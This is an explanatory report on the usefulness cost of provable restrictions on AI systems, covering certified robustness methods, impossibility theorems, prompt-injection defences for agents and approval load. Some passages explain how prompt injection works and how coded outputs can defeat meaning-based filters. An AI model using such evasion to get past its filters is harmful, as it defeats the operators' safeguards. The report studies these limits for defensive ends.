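# The Usefulness Cost of Provable Restrictions on AI Models

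## What a provable restriction is and how its cost is measured

A provable restriction is a limit on an AI system's behaviour that is mathematically proven to hold under stated assumptions. The proof covers every input of a given kind, including untested ones. Researchers have built image classifiers that provably keep their answer when someone alters a picture slightly, and language models that provably reveal very little about any one record in their training data. They have also built agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email or moving money, that provably cannot act on instructions planted in a web page. Most AI products rely on empirical safeguards, which are weaker protections that have held up in tests but have not been proven to work.

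Restricted systems offer this stronger assurance but tend to answer fewer questions, finish fewer tasks or run more slowly. The usefulness tax is that loss measured against an unrestricted baseline, which may be the same model without the restriction or the best model available. Two research groups can report quite different taxes for similar restrictions because they count different losses or choose different baselines.

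### Specification, assumptions and proof

A provable restriction consists of a specification of exactly what the system will or will not do, a set of assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and a proof that the specification follows from the assumptions. The proof often takes the form of a certificate that a small program can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same division, with a safety specification, a verifier, and a "world model", which describes mathematically how the system affects its environment and so contains most of the assumptions. A world model is necessary for a specification about consequences ("nobody comes to harm") but not for one about outputs alone ("the label stays the same").

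Moon and Varshney (2026) give a compact example in *Containment Verification*, using PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework. The framework is ordinary software that receives an action from a language model and carries it out. The specification is a policy on the framework's effects on the outside world. Such a policy can forbid things like unauthorised payments, deleted files or leaked data. The proof shows that the framework produces only permitted effects for any action its interface accepts, so it doesn't depend on the model's training or good behaviour. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checks each step.

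The central assumption is that every outside effect passes through the checked interface. The theorem does not cover an operating system bug that opens another route, so Moon and Varshney recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath. Users must also trust the policy, because software can provably obey a badly written one. The method does not cover truthfulness, which depends on the meaning of what a model writes and not on which action it takes.

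A useless system can also have a sound proof. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a certificate for an image classifier guarantees only that its answer is constant, whether or not it is right. In the paper's hypothetical example, a classifier that gives every picture the same label with the same confidence is certified on every picture but has poor accuracy. Similarly, an agent that never acts satisfies any list of forbidden actions but does nothing useful. A report of a guarantee's strength therefore means little unless it also includes how much useful work the system still does.

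### Deterministic guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and tests

A deterministic guarantee has no exceptions as long as its assumptions hold. The framework proof above is one example. Another is interval bound propagation, which can prove that a model's answer withstands adversarial alterations. These are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the model answer wrongly. The method takes the range of values each pixel could have after a permitted alteration and computes the resulting ranges through the network, layer by layer. If no values in the final ranges would change the label, no permitted alteration can change it. The size of the largest alteration the proof covers is called the radius.

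Other guarantees hold with a stated probability. In randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. The margin of that vote determines the radius:

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 1.28σ. The system estimates the shares from a finite sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the designer sets in advance.

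The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends on what the probability ranges over. In smoothing, it ranges over the system's own random draws, which an attacker can't control. Some other guarantees bound the failure rate over a stated population of inputs, and an attacker may be free to pick the inputs that cause failures. Moon and Varshney accordingly rank guarantees in three levels: empirical (the inputs someone tested), distributional (inputs drawn from a stated distribution) and universal (every possible input). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, groups systems that certainly meet their specification with systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. This report counts both as provable restrictions, provided that the probability itself comes from a proof.

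The proof method also affects the measured loss in usefulness. *SoK* (Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, distinguishes complete verification, which settles every case, from incomplete verification, which sometimes fails to certify a safe input. In its comparison, complete methods and the tightest deterministic methods could handle only models of the size used for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and larger models needed looser methods. Part of a measured loss can therefore come from the verifier failing to certify safe inputs rather than from a fault in the model.

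Empirical safeguards have no such derivation. Typically, developers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, then pay testers to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write in *Provably safe systems* that tests can prove that problems exist but not that they are absent.

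In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) study defenses against prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in material it reads as if its user had given it. They call classifiers, warning prompts and safety training "probabilistic defenses". The term can mislead, because nobody has proved a probability for any of these, so in this report's terms they are empirical safeguards. The deterministic alternative they study is information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data by origin, treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, and blocks a consequential action when untrusted data has influenced the decision to take it.

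### What a restricted system can lose

For classifiers, researchers most readily report a loss of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly under every permitted alteration. A classifier that always gives the same answer is provably stable, but with ten equally common classes its certified accuracy is only 10%, however large the permitted alterations. A model can also get worse in other ways while its accuracy holds steady. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

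For agents, the natural way to measure lost usefulness is by completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from deterministic defences at up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They also mention higher token use, which means the model has more text to process.

Coverage is the share of requests that a system answers. Cullen and colleagues describe classifiers that withhold an answer whenever an input lies too close to the border between two classes. Measuring accuracy only on the questions such a system answers can overstate its usefulness. If it answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 57 right, it is 95% accurate on those it answers but answers only 57% of all the questions correctly.

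The extra computing time depends on the method. Interval methods need extra time and memory that grow with the size of the model, and they limit how engineers can build and train it. Smoothing works with almost any model but has to run it many times for each answer, although the runs can be done in parallel.

Provable restrictions also take human effort, which benchmark scores don't measure. Someone has to write the specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues call routine for automatic controllers but hard for open-ended systems. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, one would first have to define harm. A person or a program also has to write the proof. Moon and Varshney describe manual proof work as the bottleneck in formal verification, and they had language models draft the specification, the formal model of the framework and the proof for Dafny to check. An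 organisation does most of this work once, whereas lost accuracy affects every request.

Human approvals also recur, but a restriction can reduce how many are needed. Many agents ask the user for approval before any consequential step. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that reads files on its own but needs approval for other actions. An agent with information-flow control needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action complies with the policy. Kolluri and colleagues measure "HITL (human in the loop) load", the number of approvals an agent would need across the tasks it completes.

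HITL load is the same whether the reviewer considers each proposal carefully or approves it by reflex. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that the value of approval varies with workload, interface design and familiarity, and that an agent whose reviewer approves everything is more autonomous than its settings suggest. The paper recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and inserting wrong proposals to see whether they notice.

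### Three ways to state the loss

Let U₀ be the share of tasks that the baseline completes and U₁ the share that the restricted system completes. The absolute tax is U₀ − U₁, and the relative tax is (U₀ − U₁)/U₀. The failure rate changes by a factor of (1 − U₁)/(1 − U₀).

Suppose a hypothetical agent completes 90 of 100 tasks without a restriction and 72 with it. The absolute tax is 18 percentage points and the relative tax is 20%. Failures rise from 10 to 28, or 2.8 times as many. All of these figures are correct, but they give different impressions. The table holds the relative tax at 20% and changes only the baseline.

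| Tasks completed, of 100 | Absolute tax | Relative tax | Growth of failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 40 | 10 points | 20% | 1.2 times |
| 90 → 72 | 18 points | 20% | 2.8 times |
| 95 → 76 | 19 points | 20% | 4.8 times |

The relative tax suits comparisons between easy and hard benchmarks. The failure-rate ratio better reflects the effect on users when a person must redo each failed task, but it grows very fast as U₀ approaches 1, where it is undefined. A "30% loss" is ambiguous without further detail, because a fall from 80 tasks to 50 out of 100 is a loss of 30 percentage points but 37.5% of the original output.

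Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposes a fourth measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: the extra computing needed during use to recover the lost performance. If a system has to generate two answers and keep the better one to match its baseline, the tax is 100%. This measure converts directly into money, but it is easy to miscalculate. Leike puts the tax at 40% when a tenth of tasks need four attempts, but the extra computing is only 30%, since those tasks would have needed one attempt anyway. The measure also fails where a restriction forbids the action that a task requires, because no number of attempts will help.

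### Which baseline

Comparing a model with itself, with and without the restriction, isolates the restriction's effect, which is what a researcher trying to improve the restriction needs to know. A customer deciding what to buy needs to compare the restricted agent with the best one on the market. Suppose that the invented agent's proof works only with a somewhat older model, and that the best agent on the market completes 95 tasks. The restricted agent then scores 23 points lower, a drop of 24%, and fails 5.6 times as often. The restriction accounts for 18 of those points and the model's age for the other five.

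A third candidate, the base model, makes a poor baseline. A base model is a language model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Leike notes that human raters preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the base model GPT-3 with 175 billion. A base model is such a weak comparison that almost any finished assistant shows a gain over it, even if restrictions have made the assistant less useful.

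Besides using the right model as the baseline, a comparison has to test both agents under the same conditions. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier work on protected agents did not do this. Those studies scored the protected agent on tasks it finished without human approval, but scored the unprotected agent as if a person would approve everything it did. The resulting gap combines the usefulness lost to the restriction with the usefulness lost to working unsupervised. They propose reporting TCR@k, the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals per task, for a range of values of k.

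### Pareto fronts

Most restrictions have an adjustable setting, which in randomized smoothing is the amount of noise, σ. Doubling σ would double the certified radius if the votes stayed the same, but they change because noisier pictures are harder to recognise. Each setting gives a level of usefulness and a strength of guarantee. The Pareto front is the set of settings for which no other setting improves one without worsening the other.

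A single before-and-after comparison describes only one setting. It cannot show whether a slightly weaker guarantee would have reduced usefulness by almost nothing, or whether a better design would have provided the same guarantee with a smaller loss. The ranking of two systems can also change along a curve that plots tasks completed against approvals per task. Suppose the invented agent completes 72 tasks with no approvals, 81 with one per task and 88 with three, while a competing design completes 76, 79 and 80. The competing design completes more tasks without approvals, but an office that can spare somebody to answer questions should choose the invented agent.

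Two studies of ordinary alignment training, which provides no proof, show what such fronts look like. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) took six checkpoints from each of two training methods on the language model Qwen, plotted the gain in the target value against the side effects on other values, and joined the points that no other point beat on both counts. The checkpoints from the two methods fell in different regions of the plot. Hu and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after alignment training in varying proportions, and found mixtures that were more accurate than either original and recovered much of the calibration lost in training. Measuring only the two originals would have made the trade-off look stricter than it was.

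### The older idea of an alignment tax

The word "tax" comes from the debate about AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. In 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the idea, that aligning an advanced system would add substantially to its development time. In *Current work in AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) spoke of the cost of insisting on aligned systems. According to an encyclopaedia entry titled *alignment tax*, he distinguished two responses, persuading or coordinating developers to accept the tax and doing research to reduce it.

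Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They compared models' test scores with and without a text of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, placed before each question. On two programming benchmarks, the smaller models did worse with the text, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a test of general language prediction, models of every size did slightly worse. The paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". Three months later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), defined the tax as "an additional cost for aligning the model" and presented training on human judgements as a technique with a low tax. *The case for a negative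 alignment tax* has since gone further, arguing that the significant tax people once expected looks less and less likely.

Those findings do not carry over to provable restrictions. Alignment training changes what a model tends to do, and a model that tends to help its user is more useful, so the training can easily increase usefulness overall. A provable restriction takes options away, and either leaves the model's tendencies alone or overrides them. Losing options sometimes helps a system that makes mistakes, because the blocked action would have been one, but that is luck and not the purpose of the design. The proof also reduces usefulness, because it has to hold for the worst input the specification allows, however rare, and the system may give up useful behaviour on ordinary inputs to make it hold.

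## What theorems say must be lost

Part of the loss of usefulness may come from the task itself, in which case no model or training method can avoid it. The rest comes from current methods for building restricted systems and proving things about them, and better methods could reduce it. Theorems help distinguish the two kinds of loss, but each theorem depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet. A theorem about one proof method also doesn't show whether another method would do better.

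### Accuracy that rests on fragile evidence

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that on some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after the worst permitted alteration. Certified accuracy is the share for which this can be proved, so any upper limit on robust accuracy also applies to certified accuracy.

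"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" invents a task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is very small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all of them cancels most of the noise. If η is at least 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

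The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η. This barely affects the strong feature, but it moves the centre of each weak feature from η to −η, so these features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Under these conditions, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

The bound comes from counting errors. Take p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, so δ = 0.01. The strong feature misleads on 5% of inputs. The classifier errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it errs on at most a fifth of that 5%, and on the others it correctly follows the weak features against the strong one. The attacker then reverses the weak features. On 95% of inputs the strong feature is still right and the weak ones now point the wrong way, and the classifier sides with the weak ones at least four times in five. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of 95%, which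 is 19%. (If some of its permitted errors fall on other inputs, the figure is lower still.)

| Clean accuracy (p = 0.95) | Ceiling on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the figures in the last row. Full robustness on this task therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost five percentage points. The theorem covers every possible classifier, even one with unlimited training data, so a more capable model would lose just as much accuracy.

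Researchers disagree about whether real data resemble the invented task. Tsipras and colleagues tested linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while robust training ignored them. Adding more such pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that the invented classes overlap, unlike real image classes. The invented classes follow bell curves, which have no end, so inputs with opposite labels can lie arbitrarily close together. In four image collections, they measured how far each training image lies from the nearest one with a different label, taking distance as the largest difference in any single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair with different labels in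 CIFAR-10 was 0.212 apart, while experiments usually permit alterations of 0.031. The smallest distance in any of the collections was 0.094, in a set of photographed house numbers called SVHN, after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257.

One theorem shows that if all classes lie at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every alteration smaller than r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 2r from any other class. After an alteration smaller than r, it is less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class.

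Such a classifier needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, which nobody has, and the measurements cover finite collections rather than all the pictures a system might be given. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that gap and the difficulty of training. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 93.8%, and the three most robust training methods reached 83.5% to 85.6%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the best of these to 86.4%. On SVHN, dropout brought one robust method within 1.5 points of ordinary training. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

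*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier may not be learnable from data even when a perfectly robust one exists and a learning algorithm can find a classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of tasks that all meet both conditions.

The separation measurements are good evidence that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not make a loss of accuracy unavoidable on standard image collections at the usual small radii. Better training or more capable models could therefore in principle remove the loss on these images. The measurements do not show whether a loss is avoidable for larger alterations, or for tasks where the classes overlap, such as telling a harmless mole from an early cancer in a blurred photograph.

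The more recent *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the trade-off to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label only under the conditions of the training data. A model that relies on the causes of the label instead would keep working when conditions change, but this does not cover an adversary's alterations. The paper also recommends judging a model by its accuracy under changed conditions. This partly redefines what counts as a loss, because a model without shortcuts may still score lower on data like its training set.

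### Randomized smoothing and image size

Some limits apply to only one proof method. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input and certifies a radius, whose usefulness depends on how one measures the size of an alteration. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel. Both belong to a family of measures, written ℓp, in which a higher p gives more weight to the largest changes.

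With ordinary bell-curve noise, the certified ℓ2 radius does not depend on d, the number of values in the input. For p above 2, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the radius as

r_p = r₂ / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

where r₂ is the ℓ2 radius. For ℓ∞ the divisor is √d. Suppose that the noise strength σ is 0.5, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that the winning label takes 90% of the vote against 10%. The ℓ2 radius is then 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and the ℓ∞ radius is about 0.012, or three steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels the radius drops to 0.0017. That is less than half a step, so the certificate covers no change that an ordinary image file can record. Researchers usually want protection against changes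 of 8 or 16 steps.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that no other noise drawn independently for each pixel improves on this dependence on d. Smoothing certificates have to hold for any underlying classifier, so the proof uses one that looks only at the sum of the values in the image. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the sum varies by about σ√d. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the same direction moves the sum by εd, which exceeds the noise once ε is larger than roughly σ/√d. Noise spread evenly over a cube or a similar shape does worse, with radii that shrink as fast as 1/d.

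Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reached the same limit in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* by instead fixing the radius and asking how much noise it requires. For p above 2, the variance of the noise on at least 99% of pixels must grow in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p), which is d for ℓ∞. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in a large enough image the noise obscures the picture.

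*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general version. The result covers every smoothing scheme that uses only label probabilities, even one that chooses different noise for each image. The only other requirement is a weak one, that the scheme does not make clearly different inputs indistinguishable. No such scheme can certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above the order of 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and Gaussian noise already achieves that rate.

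Standard smoothing fits these assumptions exactly, since it treats the model as a black box and counts votes. A more capable model can recognise noisier pictures and produce larger vote margins, which raises the radius, but it is still divided by √d. Avoiding this limit requires changing the method. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that collects more information about the model than its votes but is 100 times slower. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead discards directions in which the data barely vary and adds noise only in the smaller space that remains. The discarded detail may have helped clean accuracy, as the weak features did in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

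*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the ℓ2 radius that, for ordinary smoothing, does not shrink as the dimension d grows, in agreement with Kumar and colleagues. The bound contains a factor of 1/√d, but that factor multiplies a measure of the noise's total size, which grows like √d when every pixel receives the same amount of noise.

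### What interval arithmetic can and cannot represent

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each quantity in a network without tracking how the quantities depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors build up through the layers, so the method may fail to certify a network that is robust.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for some specifications no choice of network avoids the problem. They place three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, and label them negative, positive and negative. A completely robust classifier keeps each label up to the halfway marks at −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this for any network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The output of such a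 network changes continuously, so a completely robust one must output exactly zero at both halfway marks. Mirman and colleagues show that interval arithmetic then also includes zero among the possible outputs for some range strictly between the marks, where every output should be positive.

Networks with a single hidden layer face a stricter limit. Suppose that points on a line have alternating labels, and that the certificate has to cover only a fraction α of the distance from each point to the midpoint between it and its neighbor. Interval arithmetic then fails for every such network once there are 2/α + 5 points (25 for α = 0.1). The loss comes entirely from the proof method, because a single-hidden-layer network that is robust all the way to the midpoints always exists.

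Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation of the gap on CIFAR-10 between the best certified accuracy, about 60%, and the best ordinary accuracy, above 95%. The three-point theorem explains little of this gap, because it rules out only certificates that reach the halfway mark. Yang and colleagues measured the closest halfway mark on CIFAR-10 as 0.106 away, and the usual alterations go no further than 0.031.

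A newer theorem gives a more favorable result for networks that compute with the finite-precision numbers of real computers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any target function, rounded to such numbers, some network matches it exactly and interval arithmetic finds that network's true lowest and highest outputs. So if a robust classifier exists, interval arithmetic can certify a network that gives the same answers. This does not contradict the three-point theorem, which needs exact real numbers. With finite precision, an output can jump from negative to positive without passing through zero.

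Hwang and colleagues' theorem holds for almost all the components in common use. It guarantees that a suitable network exists but does not show how to train one. They report a gap on CIFAR-10 between over 99% and less than 63%. That loss therefore comes from training and proof methods, and progress in either could shrink it.

Tighter proof methods track some of the dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that several of these methods can exactly analyse networks for simple one-variable functions where interval arithmetic cannot. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) finds that even methods that analyse many units together are incomplete for networks in general. They become complete if the designer adds a moderate number of specially designed units to the network,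 or if the verifier splits the input range into pieces and handles each separately, but both approaches require extra computation.

### Filtering language by meaning

The hard part of provably restricting text is often specifying what to forbid. A filter can easily guarantee that no output contains a word from a fixed list. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studied filters that must judge meaning, such as whether a text gives instructions for a crime.

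Glukhov and colleagues first argue that no filter can correctly sort all of a code-writing chatbot's outputs into harmful and harmless. Such a chatbot can produce any program, and Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real texts and computers, which are finite, although malicious software is also hard to detect in practice. A filter can avoid having to decide every case by rejecting whatever it cannot prove harmless. This preserves the guarantee, but the system loses some harmless outputs.

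Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible code a user asks for, that the filter does not know which codes the user can read, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. Any text could then be a coded version of any other, so a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing. The operator can still permit some texts and block others by allowing only outputs from a list approved in advance, which Glukhov and colleagues describe as safe but restrictive.

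The assumption about users is extreme. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, real attackers seldom know in advance which outputs the filter permits, so they cannot choose a code that will pass it. The assumption about the model was only partly true in 2023, when language models often made mistakes when following exact instructions. It becomes truer as models improve or gain tools that run code, so greater capability makes this particular loss worse.

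Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* whether any efficient filter can work, even if it doesn't have to be right about every text. For filters on prompts, they assume that innocent prompts are varied, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that certain computations have no shortcut, which is a common assumption in cryptography. They prove that for some language models, no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter rejects both at nearly the same rate, so if it reliably blocked the harmful prompts, it would also block almost all the innocent ones.

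Output filters can examine both the prompt and the answer, but Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for them, even when the filter uses more computation than the model. The proof assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the text alone, as it might be in a long business plan with a discriminatory effect. Letting the filter reword prompts instead of rejecting them does not remove the barrier in general either.

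Operators usually run filters that use much less computation than the model, as the theorems assume. But the theorems establish only that some unfilterable models exist, and the ones in the proofs are artificial. Ball and colleagues admit this, but respond that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people considered a theoretical oddity until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016.

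The gap between a model and a fixed filter grows as the model becomes more capable. The prompt theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but the operator would then have to pay for two large models and trust the second. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Their theorems do not apply to restrictions on the form of an action, because checking those does not involve judging what a text means. Examples are the payment and deletion policies that Moon and Varshney proved for an agent framework.

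### Bounding what answers reveal

A series of harmless answers can together help somebody do harm. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore propose to limit how much a person learns about a forbidden question, whatever the individual answers look like. If the person gives the correct forbidden answer a probability of b before the conversation and a afterwards, the leakage is

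a × log(a/b)

Raising a person's confidence from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as raising it from 0.1% to 0.9%, even though both are ninefold increases, because the first leaves the person nearly certain. A system can guarantee a limit on expected leakage by sometimes returning an empty answer. How often it does so depends on the most that answering could reveal.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that guarantees a limit on the leakage of harmful information reduces usefulness for honest users. The same fact about chemistry may serve a student or a poisoner, and the mechanism does not distinguish between them. The proof assumes a limit on the number of questions and some estimate of what the person already knows. Neither assumption holds very well in practice, since people can open several accounts and their knowledge varies. A more capable model might estimate leakage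 more accurately and withhold fewer answers by mistake, but it could not remove the overlap between harmless and harmful uses, because that overlap comes from the subject matter.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents limits on protecting information inside an AI system from people who try to extract it by prompting. According to the paper, these limits hold for any architecture, including future systems more intelligent than people. They apply to systems that contain the information, so a developer could avoid them by leaving it out of the model, but then the model could not help anyone with that subject.

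### Guarantees for general systems

Some recent theorems concern systems with no fixed task. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. They prove that an accurate and trusted system must fail on some problems that a human can easily and provably solve.

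Their proofs resemble Alan Turing's argument that no program can predict whether every program will stop. In a similar puzzle, a program queries the system about whether the program will ever stop. It then does the opposite of whatever the system predicts, or runs forever if the system gives no answer. Any prediction would be false, so an accurate system must give no answer. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can work this out and conclude that the program runs forever.

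The system cannot cover some problems, however capable it becomes. The theorem gives no reason to think this loss is large, because it shows only that such problems exist, and customers seldom ask a system to predict a program built around its own answers. The theorem also uses a strict definition of human-level reasoning, which requires the system to match people on every problem.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gathers other results from 2025 and 2026 on the difficulty of checking AI systems. In one of them, Agarwal proves that deciding whether a network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, the question is undecidable. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified objectives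 remain achievable under restricted conditions.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. It accepts that a general system can be checked at a fixed moment, but proves that no algorithm can determine in advance, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. The paper concludes that only narrow AI can be permanently certified as safe.

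The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. No procedure can judge every possible modification, but a system could be designed to accept only modifications that come with a proof of safety. Such a system would have to reject some safe and useful modifications because nobody can prove them safe. A developer who releases a model with fixed parameters doesn't face this problem between releases, and can attempt a new proof for each new version.

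## Accuracy that image classifiers give up for certified robustness

An image classifier could in theory be both accurate and provably robust to small alterations, but the classifiers that researchers can certify make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones do. They lose a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy on handwritten digits and at least 34 points on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

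Almost all the evidence comes from three methods: training on interval bounds, using networks whose output cannot change faster than their input, and randomized smoothing.

### Two kinds of radius

Published results use two measures of an alteration's size, and a radius in one is not comparable to a radius in the other. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets the attacker change one value by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each, because it limits the sum of the squared changes to 36² = 1,296.

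A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8 steps of 1/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 steps, which is about twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is therefore much harder to certify, although it looks smaller. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 covers a change of only 0.65 of a step to every value, which is less than an ordinary image file can record.

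### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries ranges through a layer by multiplying their centres by the layer's weights and their half-widths by the absolute values of those weights. If a unit computes x₁ − x₂ and both inputs are 0.5 ± 0.1, the result has centre 0 and half-width 0.2. A ReLU unit then turns this range from [−0.2, 0.2] into [0, 0.2].

In an ordinary network, the ranges widen so quickly that the final ones prove nothing. IBP training therefore makes them part of the training objective. For each training picture, the program works out the smallest lead that the correct label could have over each other label, given the final ranges. It then computes the loss as if that worst case had happened. Training begins with a radius of zero and widens it gradually, because the full radius makes early training unstable. The original method also blends in the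 ordinary loss:

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

where κ falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows.

The computed worst case is usually worse than anything a real alteration could cause. Training therefore restrains the network more than robustness requires, and the network loses accuracy on unaltered pictures. Tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case, but training with them has consistently produced worse networks than training with crude intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites one explanation, that tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise.

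The more successful remedy has been to combine intervals with attacks. During training, a search program looks for the permitted alteration that does the most damage. The loss at that point is a lower bound on the true worst case, because a better attack may exist, while the interval loss is an upper bound. SABR, a method from 2023, draws a small box around the attack's result and computes intervals for that box alone. A setting called τ fixes the size of the box as a fraction of the full range. MTL-IBP, from 2024, adds the two losses in a chosen proportion:

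α × interval loss + (1 − α) × attack loss

Neither objective bounds the true worst case, so a low training loss does not prove that the model is robust. Any proof must come from a verifier, which checks each test image over the full radius after training.

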